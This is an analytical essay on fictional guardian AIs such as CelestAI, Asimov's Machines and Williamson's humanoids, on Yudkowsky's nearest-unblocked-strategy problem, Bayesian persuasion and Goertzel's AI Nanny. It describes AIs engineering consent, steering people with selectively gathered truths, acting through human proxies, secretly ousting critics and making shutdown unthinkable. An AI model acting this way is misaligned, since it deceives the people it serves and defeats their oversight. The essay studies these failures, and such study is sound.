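David, one of the first people to be uploaded, is a student who starts playing the game and becomes a pony called Light Sparks. CelestAI learns that he mostly enjoys puzzles and being appreciated for solving them, and gives him a world full of both. She also creates Butterscotch, an artificial mind designed to suit him, as a pony who likes him and wants to hear what he has been thinking about. When CelestAI offers to upload him, he is choosing between a rather solitary life and the place where his best friend lives, and he accepts.

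CelestAI does not threaten David or lie about what Equestria will be like, and he gets what she promised. But he weighs her offer against a life that has come to seem emptier, partly because of what she gave him. She also had months to prepare the offer, while he had no comparable adviser to help him consider it.

The pressure to upload is stronger for later arrivals, because each departure removes jobs and friendships from the world outside and gives the people who remain less reason to stay. The same thing happens in Williamson's Two Rivers. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI eventually has enough influence over the physical world to arrange events so that almost anyone, however reluctant, would agree to upload.

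The consent rule also doesn't cover people who don't exist yet. Nobody asked Butterscotch whether she wanted to be the sort of person who would be happy with David. Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post on a science fiction writer's site, objects to a machine creating thinking beings this way, to satisfy other people's wishes without checking whether the wishes are decent. The post calls humanity absurdly lucky, because CelestAI's makers got only a tiny detail wrong and most people survive and are happy, but it still suggests "rather tighter consent rules".

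The rule protects only beings that fit CelestAI's definition of human. Late in the story she spreads through space, turning planets into more computers, and meets other intelligent species. She isn't required to satisfy the values of those that don't fit the definition, so she takes them apart for materials.

In his launch notice, Iceman says the story is about "an optimizer", a machine that pushes the world as far as it can towards a single goal. TV Tropes lists it as cosmic horror, with a complaint that some fans took it for wish-fulfilment. Readers who disagree that sharply about the result will probably also disagree about whether David's consent was a problem.

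### Comparing the routes

The table lists one episode from each story. The Eschaton had no ban to evade, so its row describes only the restraint it usually shows.

| Machine | What it avoids or may not do | What it does instead | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Circumstances | Coercing people, by custom | Has a drone pose as an outcast and trap Gurgeh | Gurgeh, under threat and without knowing the purpose |
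| The Thunderhead | Helping or speaking to scythes | Lets a student learn that two scythes are in danger | Greyson, who knows what is at stake |
| The Eschaton | Meddling openly, except over time travel | Has an engineer sabotage a fleet | Martin, who knows what he is doing, though the admirals don't |
| CelestAI | Uploading people without consent | Makes a world and a friend to suit David | David, who knows what he is agreeing to but not how far CelestAI prepared him for it |

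Human agents are useful to a machine because most bans apply only to the machine. Using them is also the easiest method to discover. Martin could confess, and an engineer could find the fault in the drive. Greyson could tell Citra who sent him. Special Circumstances avoids this problem by telling Gurgeh so little that he could not have revealed the plan even if Azad had tortured him on the first day.

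A machine can get what it wants by failing to act, which requires no agent and leaves no evidence. Asimov's First Law forbids harmful inaction, but the Thunderhead's rule requires the AI to stand by even while scythes are being killed. An AI that wanted a particular scythe dead could therefore let others do the killing without breaking the rule.

A machine's omissions have more effect the more people already rely on it. When the Thunderhead stops talking to everyone, billions of people lose their adviser and closest companion on the same day. Being helpful therefore gives a machine the power to influence people through omission, whether or not it plans to use that power.

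Arranging circumstances takes more knowledge than giving orders. The Minds in *Excession* had to predict that the Affront would use the warships, and Mawhrin-Skel had to know that Gurgeh wanted the perfect win enough to cheat for it. The Chelgrian war followed from a wrong prediction of this kind. Contact could not call off the revolution the way it could have withdrawn an order, because the Chelgrians believed the revolution was their own.

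Cultivated consent differs because the machine changes the person as well as the situation. Gurgeh was the same vain man before and after the drone tempted him, but Marain may have given him some of his values, and Butterscotch changed what David wanted from his life. The machine can then ask for consent honestly, because the person's honest answer is now the one it wants.

CelestAI can also wait, because under her rule a refusal lasts only until she asks again, while consent is final. Suppose a man is so opposed to uploading that he has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing on any given day. If CelestAI asks him every day and his mood on one day doesn't affect the next, the chance that he is still refusing after ten years is 0.999^3650, or about 2.6%. This calculation assumes that she never becomes more persuasive and that his life outside never gets worse, but in the story she does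 become more persuasive and life outside does get worse.

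## Which rules would have stopped these machines?

Hanna forbade CelestAI to upload anybody without consent, so CelestAI got nearly everybody to consent. A rule like this removes some of a machine's actions, but it limits steering only if the remaining actions lead to far fewer outcomes. Hanna's rule still let CelestAI talk to people, create friends for them, and ask again the next day.

How much a machine can do with its remaining actions depends on how well it predicts people. Suppose a machine may do nothing except write one letter to a mayor, and everything in the letter must be true. It can include or leave out each of twenty facts, which gives it 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible letters, and each letter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of persuading the mayor to build a certain bridge. If the machine can't predict the mayor's reactions, it has to pick a letter more or less at random and will almost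 certainly fail. But if it predicts them perfectly, it will succeed as long as at least one of the letters would work, and the probability of that is about 99.997% if the chances are independent.

Real letters that differ by a single fact would have similar effects, so the chances would not be independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, the same rule applies to both machines and restrains only the one that understands the mayor poorly. Designers who test a rule on a weak machine may therefore learn little about how it will work on a strong one.

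### Nearest unblocked strategies

According to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, when programmers forbid bad actions one at a time, an AI tends to switch to the permitted action closest in effect to the one just forbidden. He named this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety.

In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it gets smarter, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the prohibited list. It plans to research a new drug, and they forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug by force. It then considers building a separate system or paying people to do the job, and running an advertising campaign so that people take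 heroin voluntarily. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

The patches fail because the AI switches to the next-best plan. Suppose, with invented scores, that it values giving out heroin at 100 points, cocaine at 99, the advertising campaign at 90 and taking out the garbage at 10. A penalty of 100 points brings heroin down to zero, so the AI switches to cocaine, which is worth only one point less than heroin was. To make the garbage its best option again, the programmers have to penalise every plan worth more than 10 points, including plans that neither they nor the AI has thought of yet.

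Two of the AI's plans also appear in the later stories. The Thunderhead relied on a human, Greyson, to do what it could not do itself, and CelestAI kept persuading people until they volunteered.

Yudkowsky expects the problem only under three conditions. First, the machine chooses actions by their consequences, so it will favour a similar action for the same reason it favoured the forbidden one. Second, its setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. Banning the centre square in tic-tac-toe is safe because designers have only eight other squares to check. Third, the machine lacks a complete account of what its designers value. Chess is complicated too, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the definition.

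The last condition may explain why most of Banks's Minds don't look for ways around their taboo on reading people's thoughts. They find mind-reading disgusting, so a close substitute would disgust them too. CelestAI has no such feeling about uploading people against their will, so she treats Hanna's rule as just an obstacle and finds a way around it.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented on the page that a machine built to maximise one thing, with bad methods ruled out afterwards, looked doomed for many reasons. He expected sensible people to work on other designs, and would not have called this one a serious problem. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's own alternative, an AI that does what people would approve of, would have the same problem once somebody worked out the details.

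The stories can't settle that disagreement, because the designers in them build the kind of machine that Christiano thinks sensible people will avoid. Sledge gave the humanoids a goal and then added an exception to protect himself. Hanna also started with a goal, then restricted how CelestAI could pursue it.

Yudkowsky advises listing the kinds of action a machine may take and forbidding everything else. This is safer than listing forbidden actions, because plans nobody has thought of are forbidden by default. But the machine that writes to the mayor can still get its bridge built, even though it is allowed only one kind of action.

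### Steering with true statements

A machine might be able to steer people even if they know its goal and it never misleads them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with an example about a prosecutor and a judge.

The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

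With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because a 30% chance of guilt is below her standard. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

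| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The judge is right 70 times out of 100 with the prosecutor's evidence, which is no better than with no evidence at all. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. She is still behaving rationally, since each flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. At exactly 50% either verdict would be rational, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. This assumption hardly affects the result, because if the investigation flagged 29 innocent people, the chance of guilt would rise to 50.8% and she would still convict 59 people.

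The prosecutor already discloses everything, so a duty to do so would not help her. A rule that stopped him would have to cover what he looks for as well as what he reports. This matters for a guardian machine because it usually decides for itself what to investigate.

The example assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, that she has no other evidence, and that he can't hide or falsify a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think some real situations come close to meeting these assumptions. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers register the design of a trial before they enrol anybody. They also cite a software company that offers a limited trial version, which customers can test for themselves.

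Williamson's humanoids also offer a free trial, but Aurora is in a worse position than the judge. She sees that the machine can cook and teach music, but she doesn't know that it will later take away her novels. Convictions stay down at 60% because the judge knows how the investigation was designed. If the judge wrongly believed that it flagged only guilty people, the prosecutor could get everybody convicted by choosing an investigation that flagged everybody and reporting every result truthfully. Nobody can follow the reasoning of Asimov's Machines, so the people they advise are probably closer to this misinformed judge.

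People can partly protect themselves by asking for stronger evidence. In the example, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the share of defendants who are guilty divided by the certainty the judge requires, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the highest rate would fall to 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. The prosecutor would have to choose a much better investigation, and the judge would reach the right verdict about 97% of the time. But she would have to acquit even a defendant who was 80% likely to be guilty, which would be difficult for a judge who thinks acquitting a guilty person is as bad as convicting an innocent one.

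The prosecutor also needs accurate information about the judge. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) presents a newer version of the problem, in which the prosecutor is inexperienced and no longer knows how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. The guilty share could be 20%, if half of those convicted and none of those acquitted were guilty, or 70%, if all of those convicted and half of those acquitted were.

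A wrong guess about the share of defendants who are guilty can leave the prosecutor with no convictions. Suppose he designs his investigation for a share of 30%, and the judge knows that the real share is 20%. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags 20 guilty people and about 34 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then only 37% likely to be guilty, so the judge acquits everybody.

Unlike this prosecutor, a benevolent machine would presumably want what is good for the judge, but it would not necessarily be more open. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce the information that passes between them.

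### Testing eight rules

The table lists eight rules that a cautious designer might write. It shows how each rule, applied alone, would have worked in the stories if the machine always obeyed the letter of it.

| Rule | A machine it would stop | A machine that could obey and carry on | Useful help it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no force | The humanoids, when they operate on people's brains | Asimov's Machines, which only give advice | Dragging a child out of traffic |
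| Do no harm | Asimov's Machines, if losing a plant counts as harm | The humanoids, if brain surgery counts as treatment | Closing a dangerous factory whose workers need the wages |
| Tell no lies | Special Circumstances, whose drone poses as an outcast | CelestAI, who tells David the truth about Equestria | Misleading a murderer about where his victim is hiding |
| Do nothing to people without their consent | Giskard, who secretly alters minds | CelestAI, who prepares people until they agree | Treating an unconscious patient |
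| Give true reasons on request | Asimov's Machines, when Byerley and Silver ask about the steel | The humanoids, when they explain why sweets and stoves are dangerous | Keeping one person's secrets from another |
| Stay within a limited field | The humanoids, if they may only do housework | Asimov's Machines, whose field is the whole economy | Putting out a fire in the house next door |
| Hand over control after a fixed term | The humanoids, who intend to serve forever | CelestAI, if she uploads everybody in time | Running hospitals that still need the machine when the term ends |
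| Let people switch it off | The humanoids, when Sledge goes back to correct them | The Thunderhead, if nobody wants to lose it | Protecting people when a corrupt official switches it off |

No rule in the table stops every machine, but some work much better together. A machine that must give reasons could invent them unless it is also forbidden to lie. Under both rules, Asimov's Machine could not have told Byerley and Silver that the matter admitted of no explanation. If Calvin is right, it would have had to tell them that it was easing the directors of World Steel out of their jobs.

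The same pair of rules would also make the Machine less useful. Its correction for a stubborn manager works only if he doesn't know about it, and he would find out if he asked for its reasons. The rules would stop the Machine from quietly making up for careless managers as well as from tricking hostile ones.

Somebody also has to ask, and Ching did not. He was surprised that the Machine had not warned Vrasayana, but he let the matter drop. Even if he had asked, a complete answer might have run to millions of figures, and the Machine would have had to choose which to include in a summary he could read. That would have put it in much the same position as the machine that writes to the mayor.

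Knowing CelestAI's reasons might not have changed David's mind. He might still have wanted to live with Butterscotch after learning that CelestAI had created her to suit him. Similarly, the judge knows why she is seeing the prosecutor's evidence and still convicts.

Designers can tighten the consent rule by limiting how often a machine may ask. If CelestAI could ask only once a year, the man with a one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing each time would have a 99% chance of still refusing after ten years, compared with 2.6% if she asked every day. But she would have a year to prepare each request, and could use it to create a friend for him who never mentions uploading but makes him wish he could stay.

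Of the eight rules, limiting the machine's field is the closest to Yudkowsky's list of permitted actions. It would have worked well in Two Rivers, where humanoids did the work of cooks, bankers, lawyers' assistants and traffic police. A humanoid confined to kitchens could still have taken away Aurora's sweets, but it could not have bankrupted her husband. The rule is much weaker when everything else depends on the permitted field. Nearly everybody's job depends on the economy, so a machine confined to economic planning can still decide who keeps an important job.

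A fixed term and an off switch let people stop the machine if the other rules fail, but they don't restrict what it does while it is running. Sledge needed a way to stop the humanoids when he discovered his mistake, but he had deliberately built them without an off switch because the people most eager to control them wanted an army. A switch that several people had to operate together might have reduced that danger, though it would also have made the humanoids harder to stop.

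If a machine is forbidden to resist its off switch, the nearest unblocked strategy is to make sure that nobody wants to use the switch. Calvin believes Asimov's Machines do this. The Society for Humanity includes the people most likely to shut them down, and its members keep losing their jobs. People are also reluctant to switch off a machine they depend on, even if it hasn't schemed to prevent them. The 1.7 billion people of the Eastern Region live mostly on yeast, and shutting off the Machine that plans its production might leave many of them hungry. CelestAI's population lives inside her computers, so by the end of the story, switching her off would kill nearly everyone. A switch is therefore easiest to use early on, when people have had the least time to learn whether they need to use it.

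None of the eight rules would require a machine to speak up when nobody asks. A duty to warn people would have helped Vrasayana, but it would bring back the second half of the First Law, which requires robots to step in whenever they see harm coming. A narrower duty, to warn people only about the effects of the machine's own advice, would cover his case without requiring robots to intervene in everyday life.

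### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a real guardian machine with several of these rules built in. He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that it lets small groups do more and more damage, and that people are getting worse at keeping track of it. He also thought permanent restrictions on technology would be undesirable. His machine would keep the world under control while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely.

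The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Goertzel would have it help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent any technology that would threaten its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also have to hand over control within 200 years, avoid any result that a strong majority of people would object to if they knew about it beforehand, and listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals.

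Goertzel chose the name "Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But his machine must hand control to a more intelligent AI, so its departure would not put people back in charge. It would also supervise the research meant to produce its successor while under orders to block dangerous technologies, so people might have to convince the Nanny that the successor was safe.

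Goertzel calls the 200-year limit somewhat arbitrary, and he suggests that people could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries if they still hadn't solved the problem by then. The abstract of his journal article *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) mentions a version that would hold back superhuman AI forever. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake.

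The majority rule is more original. It depends on what people would think if they knew the facts, so the machine could not satisfy it just by hiding what it was doing. This would have been a serious obstacle to Williamson's humanoids, because the people of Two Rivers filled in their order forms without knowing about the brain operations on Wing IV, and most would surely have objected if they had known. The rule might weaken later, though, because people whose brains the humanoids have altered no longer object to anything the humanoids do.

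Asimov's Machines would be much more likely to pass. If a strong majority means two-thirds, then in a world of 3.3 billion people the rule would protect Vrasayana only if 2.2 billion of them objected to what happened to him. The Machine could still go ahead if 60%, or nearly two billion people, objected.

The story also gives evidence that many people would not have minded. Byerley wanted to outlaw the Society for Humanity and remove all its members from responsible posts, whereas the Machines took important jobs away from only a few of them. People who would accept Byerley's plan would be unlikely to object to the Machines' milder one.

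But Byerley was only one man, and he never carried out his plan, so nobody knows what the public would have accepted. His ban would also have been a public law, which people could argue about and repeal. They might support it and still object to a machine that did the same thing in secret. Calvin thinks people would resist if they learned where the Machines were taking them.

The answer depends on how the Machine describes its action. Hardly anyone would oppose letting an efficient iodine plant open in Vrasayana's city, but far more people might oppose the secret programme it was part of, which aimed to remove the Machines' critics from power. Goertzel's rule doesn't specify whether the Machine should consider each step separately or the programme as a whole. A machine that wanted to continue the programme would have a good reason to consider only the separate steps.

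Nobody would vote, so the Nanny would have to predict what people would think of each result. The rule would fail whenever the Nanny was wrong about the result itself. The Chelgrians would have opposed a civil war that killed billions of them, but Contact did not expect its reforms to cause one.

According to an entry on the AI discussion site LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building an AI that people could trust permanently. Goertzel thinks his machine would be much easier to build, mainly because it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent.

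He is probably right that his plan avoids that difficulty. But two of his rules require the Nanny to know what people would oppose and what its designers meant. A machine that reliably knew both would already have solved a large part of the problem he wanted to postpone. He admits that the Nanny might misunderstand even the instruction to consider whether it has misunderstood, and he recommends getting to know the machine before giving it much power.

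Goertzel also responds to the fear that the Nanny would become a dictator. He says that power corrupts humans because of their psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals would have no reason to turn selfish. But Williamson's humanoids do their damage without turning selfish, by faithfully following the goal Sledge gave them. The Nanny's strong inhibition against changing its goals would make the same kind of mistake hard to correct.

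Goertzel calls his own proposal odious, compares it to government, and asks for a realistic alternative that is less odious. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that these seven goals are the right ones.

### Written rules for current AI models

AI companies now publish rules on covert influence and rule-dodging for their models. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If they would be uncomfortable disclosing how they are influencing somebody, they should treat that as a warning sign. They should also report that they can't do a task rather than get around a safeguard. In its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts, and asks them to respect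 the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter. Microsoft published a draft code in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft's models would have to accept correction and shutdown, communicate in ways people can understand, and treat any violation of the code as a failure. That last rule should discourage a model from breaking the code to finish a task, but a nearest unblocked strategy doesn't break the letter of any rule. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft also forbids models to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned to revise it by the end of 2026 to guide the models it develops from 2027.

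## If the guidance is good, what is wrong with being guided?

By the end of "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin has more or less persuaded Stephen Byerley that the Machines run the world and are quietly removing their critics. He concludes that the Society for Humanity was right and that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies, "It never had any, really." She says people were always at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand, the climate, and the fortunes of war. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because people can now avoid every conflict.

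In Asimov's story, Byerley can't easily object, since he made much the same argument earlier in the evening. He said that force never really settled Europe's dynastic, religious and colonial wars, and that each quarrel faded once the economy or society had changed around it. If that is true, the people who fought those wars had less influence on the future than they believed.

### Weather, markets and plans

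Calvin puts the climate, war and the economy in one list, but they govern people in different ways. A drought can ruin a farmer without being directed at him, and if he plants a hardier crop, the next year's weather won't get worse to offset this. The Machines do adjust to what people do. If a steel manager produces less than his Machine asks for, it will ask for more next time.

People have also gained some control over nature by studying it. Lincoln Ngoma boasts that his people have wiped out the tsetse fly and turned deserts into gardens. Studying a Machine would give people much less control, because it studies them too and doesn't reveal its plans.

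The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) similarly holds that bad weather and disease make people vulnerable but dominate them only metaphorically, because to complain of domination is to complain about how other people treat us.

Markets are a harder case, since people make them but nobody plans their results. The encyclopedia describes William Clare Roberts's reading of Karl Marx, in which market forces dominate people. Regardless of what he thinks is worth making, a producer must make whatever is most profitable or lose out to someone who does. He also can't argue with a market, only compete in it. On this view, Rama Vrasayana was already unfree before anybody built a Machine. The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. He thinks only agents can dominate, and that markets and customs merely give some agents power over others.

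Even if Roberts is right, Calvin's reply does not excuse the Machines. It gives Vrasayana a complaint against markets as well. But the Machine is an agent, so it could have warned him that a better plant was coming, which a market could not have done.

### The kindly master

It may still seem odd to object to an agent's power if the agent uses it well. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Mounk and Pettit discuss an example from ancient Rome of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he wants. Nobody interferes with him, so if freedom means being left alone, he is free. The Romans said he was not, because he could do as he liked only while his master allowed it.

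Pettit's other example is the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed it in the 1760s but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists no longer had to pay the tax, but they were still subject to Parliament's will.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party and calls the slave's condition domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with somebody's choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere with that person's choices more or less at will, whether or not it ever does.

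Misrepresentation includes deception and manipulation, so a machine can interfere with people without using force. The Machine interferes with a steel manager if it gets him to produce the right amount of steel by misleading him about how much is needed. If Calvin is right, it may also have interfered with the engineer Francisco Villafranca by giving him a false answer.

Pettit seriously objects to such power only when it extends to what he calls basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house and making contracts. He accepts that people may not need protection from trivial penalties. Calvin could reply that the Machines do only minimal harm, but Vrasayana's loss of the plant he ran was not trivial, and the Machines could do the same to anyone who works for a living. They also interpret the limit on harm themselves.

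According to Pettit, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Underhill has good reason for fear when he tells a humanoid that everything is wonderful. Ngoma isn't afraid of his Machine. But Pettit thinks that people can be dominated without knowing it, and his test is whether Ngoma has good reason to be afraid, even if he isn't. If Calvin is right, what happened to the last engineer on Ngoma's canal gives Ngoma good reason to be afraid.

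Calvin's claim that people never had a say also has a philosophical version. If the possibility of interference alone is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated, because any group could gang up on any individual. The Machines would then have taken nothing away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor whose students could drive her out of the classroom if they all decided to.

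Pettit answers that the students could become a dominating group but are not one yet, because none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. The encyclopedia contrasts the professor with a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners and staff can throw him out without meeting first, since each can count on the others' support. The Machines are much more like the diners and staff than the students. They already exist, they work from one another's results, and in Calvin's view they act for the same purpose.

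### Sparrow's argument about pets

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea of freedom to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence try to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument has four premises:

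1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power is arbitrary unless the people under it can make it serve their interests as they see them. They must be able to challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do, but it could still do whatever it wanted.

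He concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree, so anyone who thinks there is a real risk of creating one should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

Sparrow's premise that a superintelligence could defeat the limits humans set on it comes from the people he is criticising. They care so much about making a superintelligence friendly because they expect to be unable to control it. Anyone who thinks people could keep a working off switch has no reason to accept Sparrow's conclusion, but also has less reason to worry about friendliness.

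Asimov's Machines are a good test of the premise about friendliness, because the First Law is supposed to make it impossible for them to want to harm people. Sparrow grants that such a machine might be compatible with human freedom. But he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he wonders whether something that cannot form certain desires is really an agent. He also warns that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests might stick to it even when ours differed.

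That warning applies to the Machines. The First Law requires them to prevent harm but lets them decide what counts as harm. Calvin thinks they may be leading the world towards whatever society they judge best for people. If people preferred something else, they could not make the Machines listen. The Machines would then dominate them, even though no Machine could be malicious.

### Luck's reply about God

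In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replaces the superintelligence in Sparrow's argument with God. God could interfere in anybody's life, and people could neither overthrow God nor look God in the eye as an equal. According to Sparrow, a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, so God's goodness makes no difference. If Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe in God, and says they must reject one of the premises.

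Some people would accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. The comparison gives a reader like him no reason to disagree with Sparrow, so Luck needs a further argument.

Luck describes two futures in which a friendly AI helps people become rich, decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates sentient life everywhere. In the other, the AI stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, although it dominates people. He concludes that people should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons.

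The example is persuasive, but the AI in it protects aliens from people. Republicans don't believe that anyone should be free to slaughter their neighbours, and they have always relied on laws to prevent it. The Machines claim the further power to manage people for their own good, and Luck's two futures do little to support that.

Luck's comparison with parents comes closer. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. But Luck agrees that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he does not argue that people are too immature to govern themselves.

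The two philosophers disagree less than their titles suggest. Luck spends much of his paper confirming that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. He also says creating one might be very bad, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent. Sparrow allows that people might, in some circumstances, be right to become an AI's pets, though he calls the prospect "threat rather than promise".

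Sparrow and Luck disagree about what people lose under a good master. Sparrow thinks they lose something important even if the master never mistreats them. Luck says that if such an AI turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. But he also says a good dominator must weigh each interference against the harm it does to people's freedom. If even a good dominator does such harm, Luck is closer to Sparrow than his conclusion implies, and they mainly need to settle how large a benefit would make up for it.

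### Nothing left to do

In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that the Minds in Banks's Culture take the role of main character away from humans, which would be true even if they never meddled with anyone. He compares them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help Aslan defeat a witch, but he could have done it without them. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer to have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to displace them as main characters. He suspects that many would.

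Banks answers that the Culture justifies its easy life by helping less fortunate civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work better and faster by themselves. He also thinks that rescuing others cannot give life a lasting purpose, since the rescuers may run out of people to rescue. He would like humans to become more intelligent gradually, and perhaps grow into Minds themselves. A commenter replies that at least one person would want to become more intelligent as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else. Another argues that people need the Minds to protect them from anyone who tries to seize power. That may be true, but Yudkowsky could still regard the Minds as a drawback people accept for safety.

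Williamson's title, "With Folded Hands", describes this kind of loss. In the last lines, a humanoid is driving Underhill home, and he sits with his hands folded on his knees because there is nothing left for him to do. He is worse off than a Culture citizen, since the humanoids also forbid him things and might operate on his brain. His daughter Gay is easier to compare with a Culture citizen, because she gave up the violin when she could never match the humanoids.

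Gay's reaction is understandable but not inevitable. People still play chess decades after computers became better at it, and nearly every violinist knows of a better one. Yudkowsky could accept this, since his objection is that the Culture offers people only games, without lasting consequences. A chess player can enjoy a game that matters to nobody else, but a doctor may find it harder to enjoy treating patients who would be better off with a machine.

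Guidance does not always leave people idle. In "The Evitable Conflict", Europe is in decline, with a shrinking population and no new ideas. Madame Szegeczowska compares it to Greece under the Romans, which she calls "a sort of death, but it was restful". But Ngoma's region, which also has a Machine, is full of building projects and always short of workers. Yudkowsky might ask how much these people decide through their work if the Machine has already chosen the future they are building.

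### Keeping the guidance secret

Unlike the Roman slave, most people in Asimov's world do not know that they have a master. Calvin believes that the Machines conceal their plans partly to spare people's pride. In "Evidence", she says that a robot politician would leave office after a decent term for the same reason, because it could not hurt people by letting them know that a robot had ruled them. She says this to Byerley, who she believes is a robot. He later has his body atomised, so nobody can prove it. If she is right, Byerley has been keeping a similar secret from his voters, even though the Machines' secret rule horrifies him.

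The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended such secrets in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce, and some actions do good only if few people know about them. A doctor might comfort one dying patient with a lie, but if everyone knew that doctors did this, no dying patient would believe them. Sidgwick accepted that it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. He added that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly quiet too. The Machine was equally secretive when Byerley and Vincent Silver asked about the steel, refusing even to admit that it had an explanation.

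Another British philosopher, Bernard Williams, attacked this view in the 1980s as "Government House" utilitarianism, after the official residences of colonial governors. In such a system, a small elite knows the real reasons for the rules and manages the beliefs of everyone else, who follow the rules without knowing why. Under the Machines, no human belongs to the elite, and even the World Co-ordinator has to guess at the reasons.

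Other philosophers have demanded that power operate by public rules. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls argued in 1971 that citizens of a just society should know the principles behind its institutions. Sparrow quotes Pettit's similar demand that people everywhere in society be able to challenge every idea that guides the state.

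This does not rule out every secret. A tax office can announce that it will audit people at random without saying whom it will choose, and the public can debate that policy. The Machines could not announce that they would quietly ruin anyone who threatened them, because the Society's members would then know whom to blame, and many other people would probably join the Society.

In a 2010 defence of Sidgwick, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that people who judge actions by their consequences must accept that secrecy can sometimes make an action right. That probably does follow from the view. But one consequence of secrecy is that other people cannot correct mistakes. People could trace the labour shortage in Mexico to a gap in the Machine's data because they knew what it was trying to do. If a similar gap were leading it to build a caste system, nobody would know to correct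 it.

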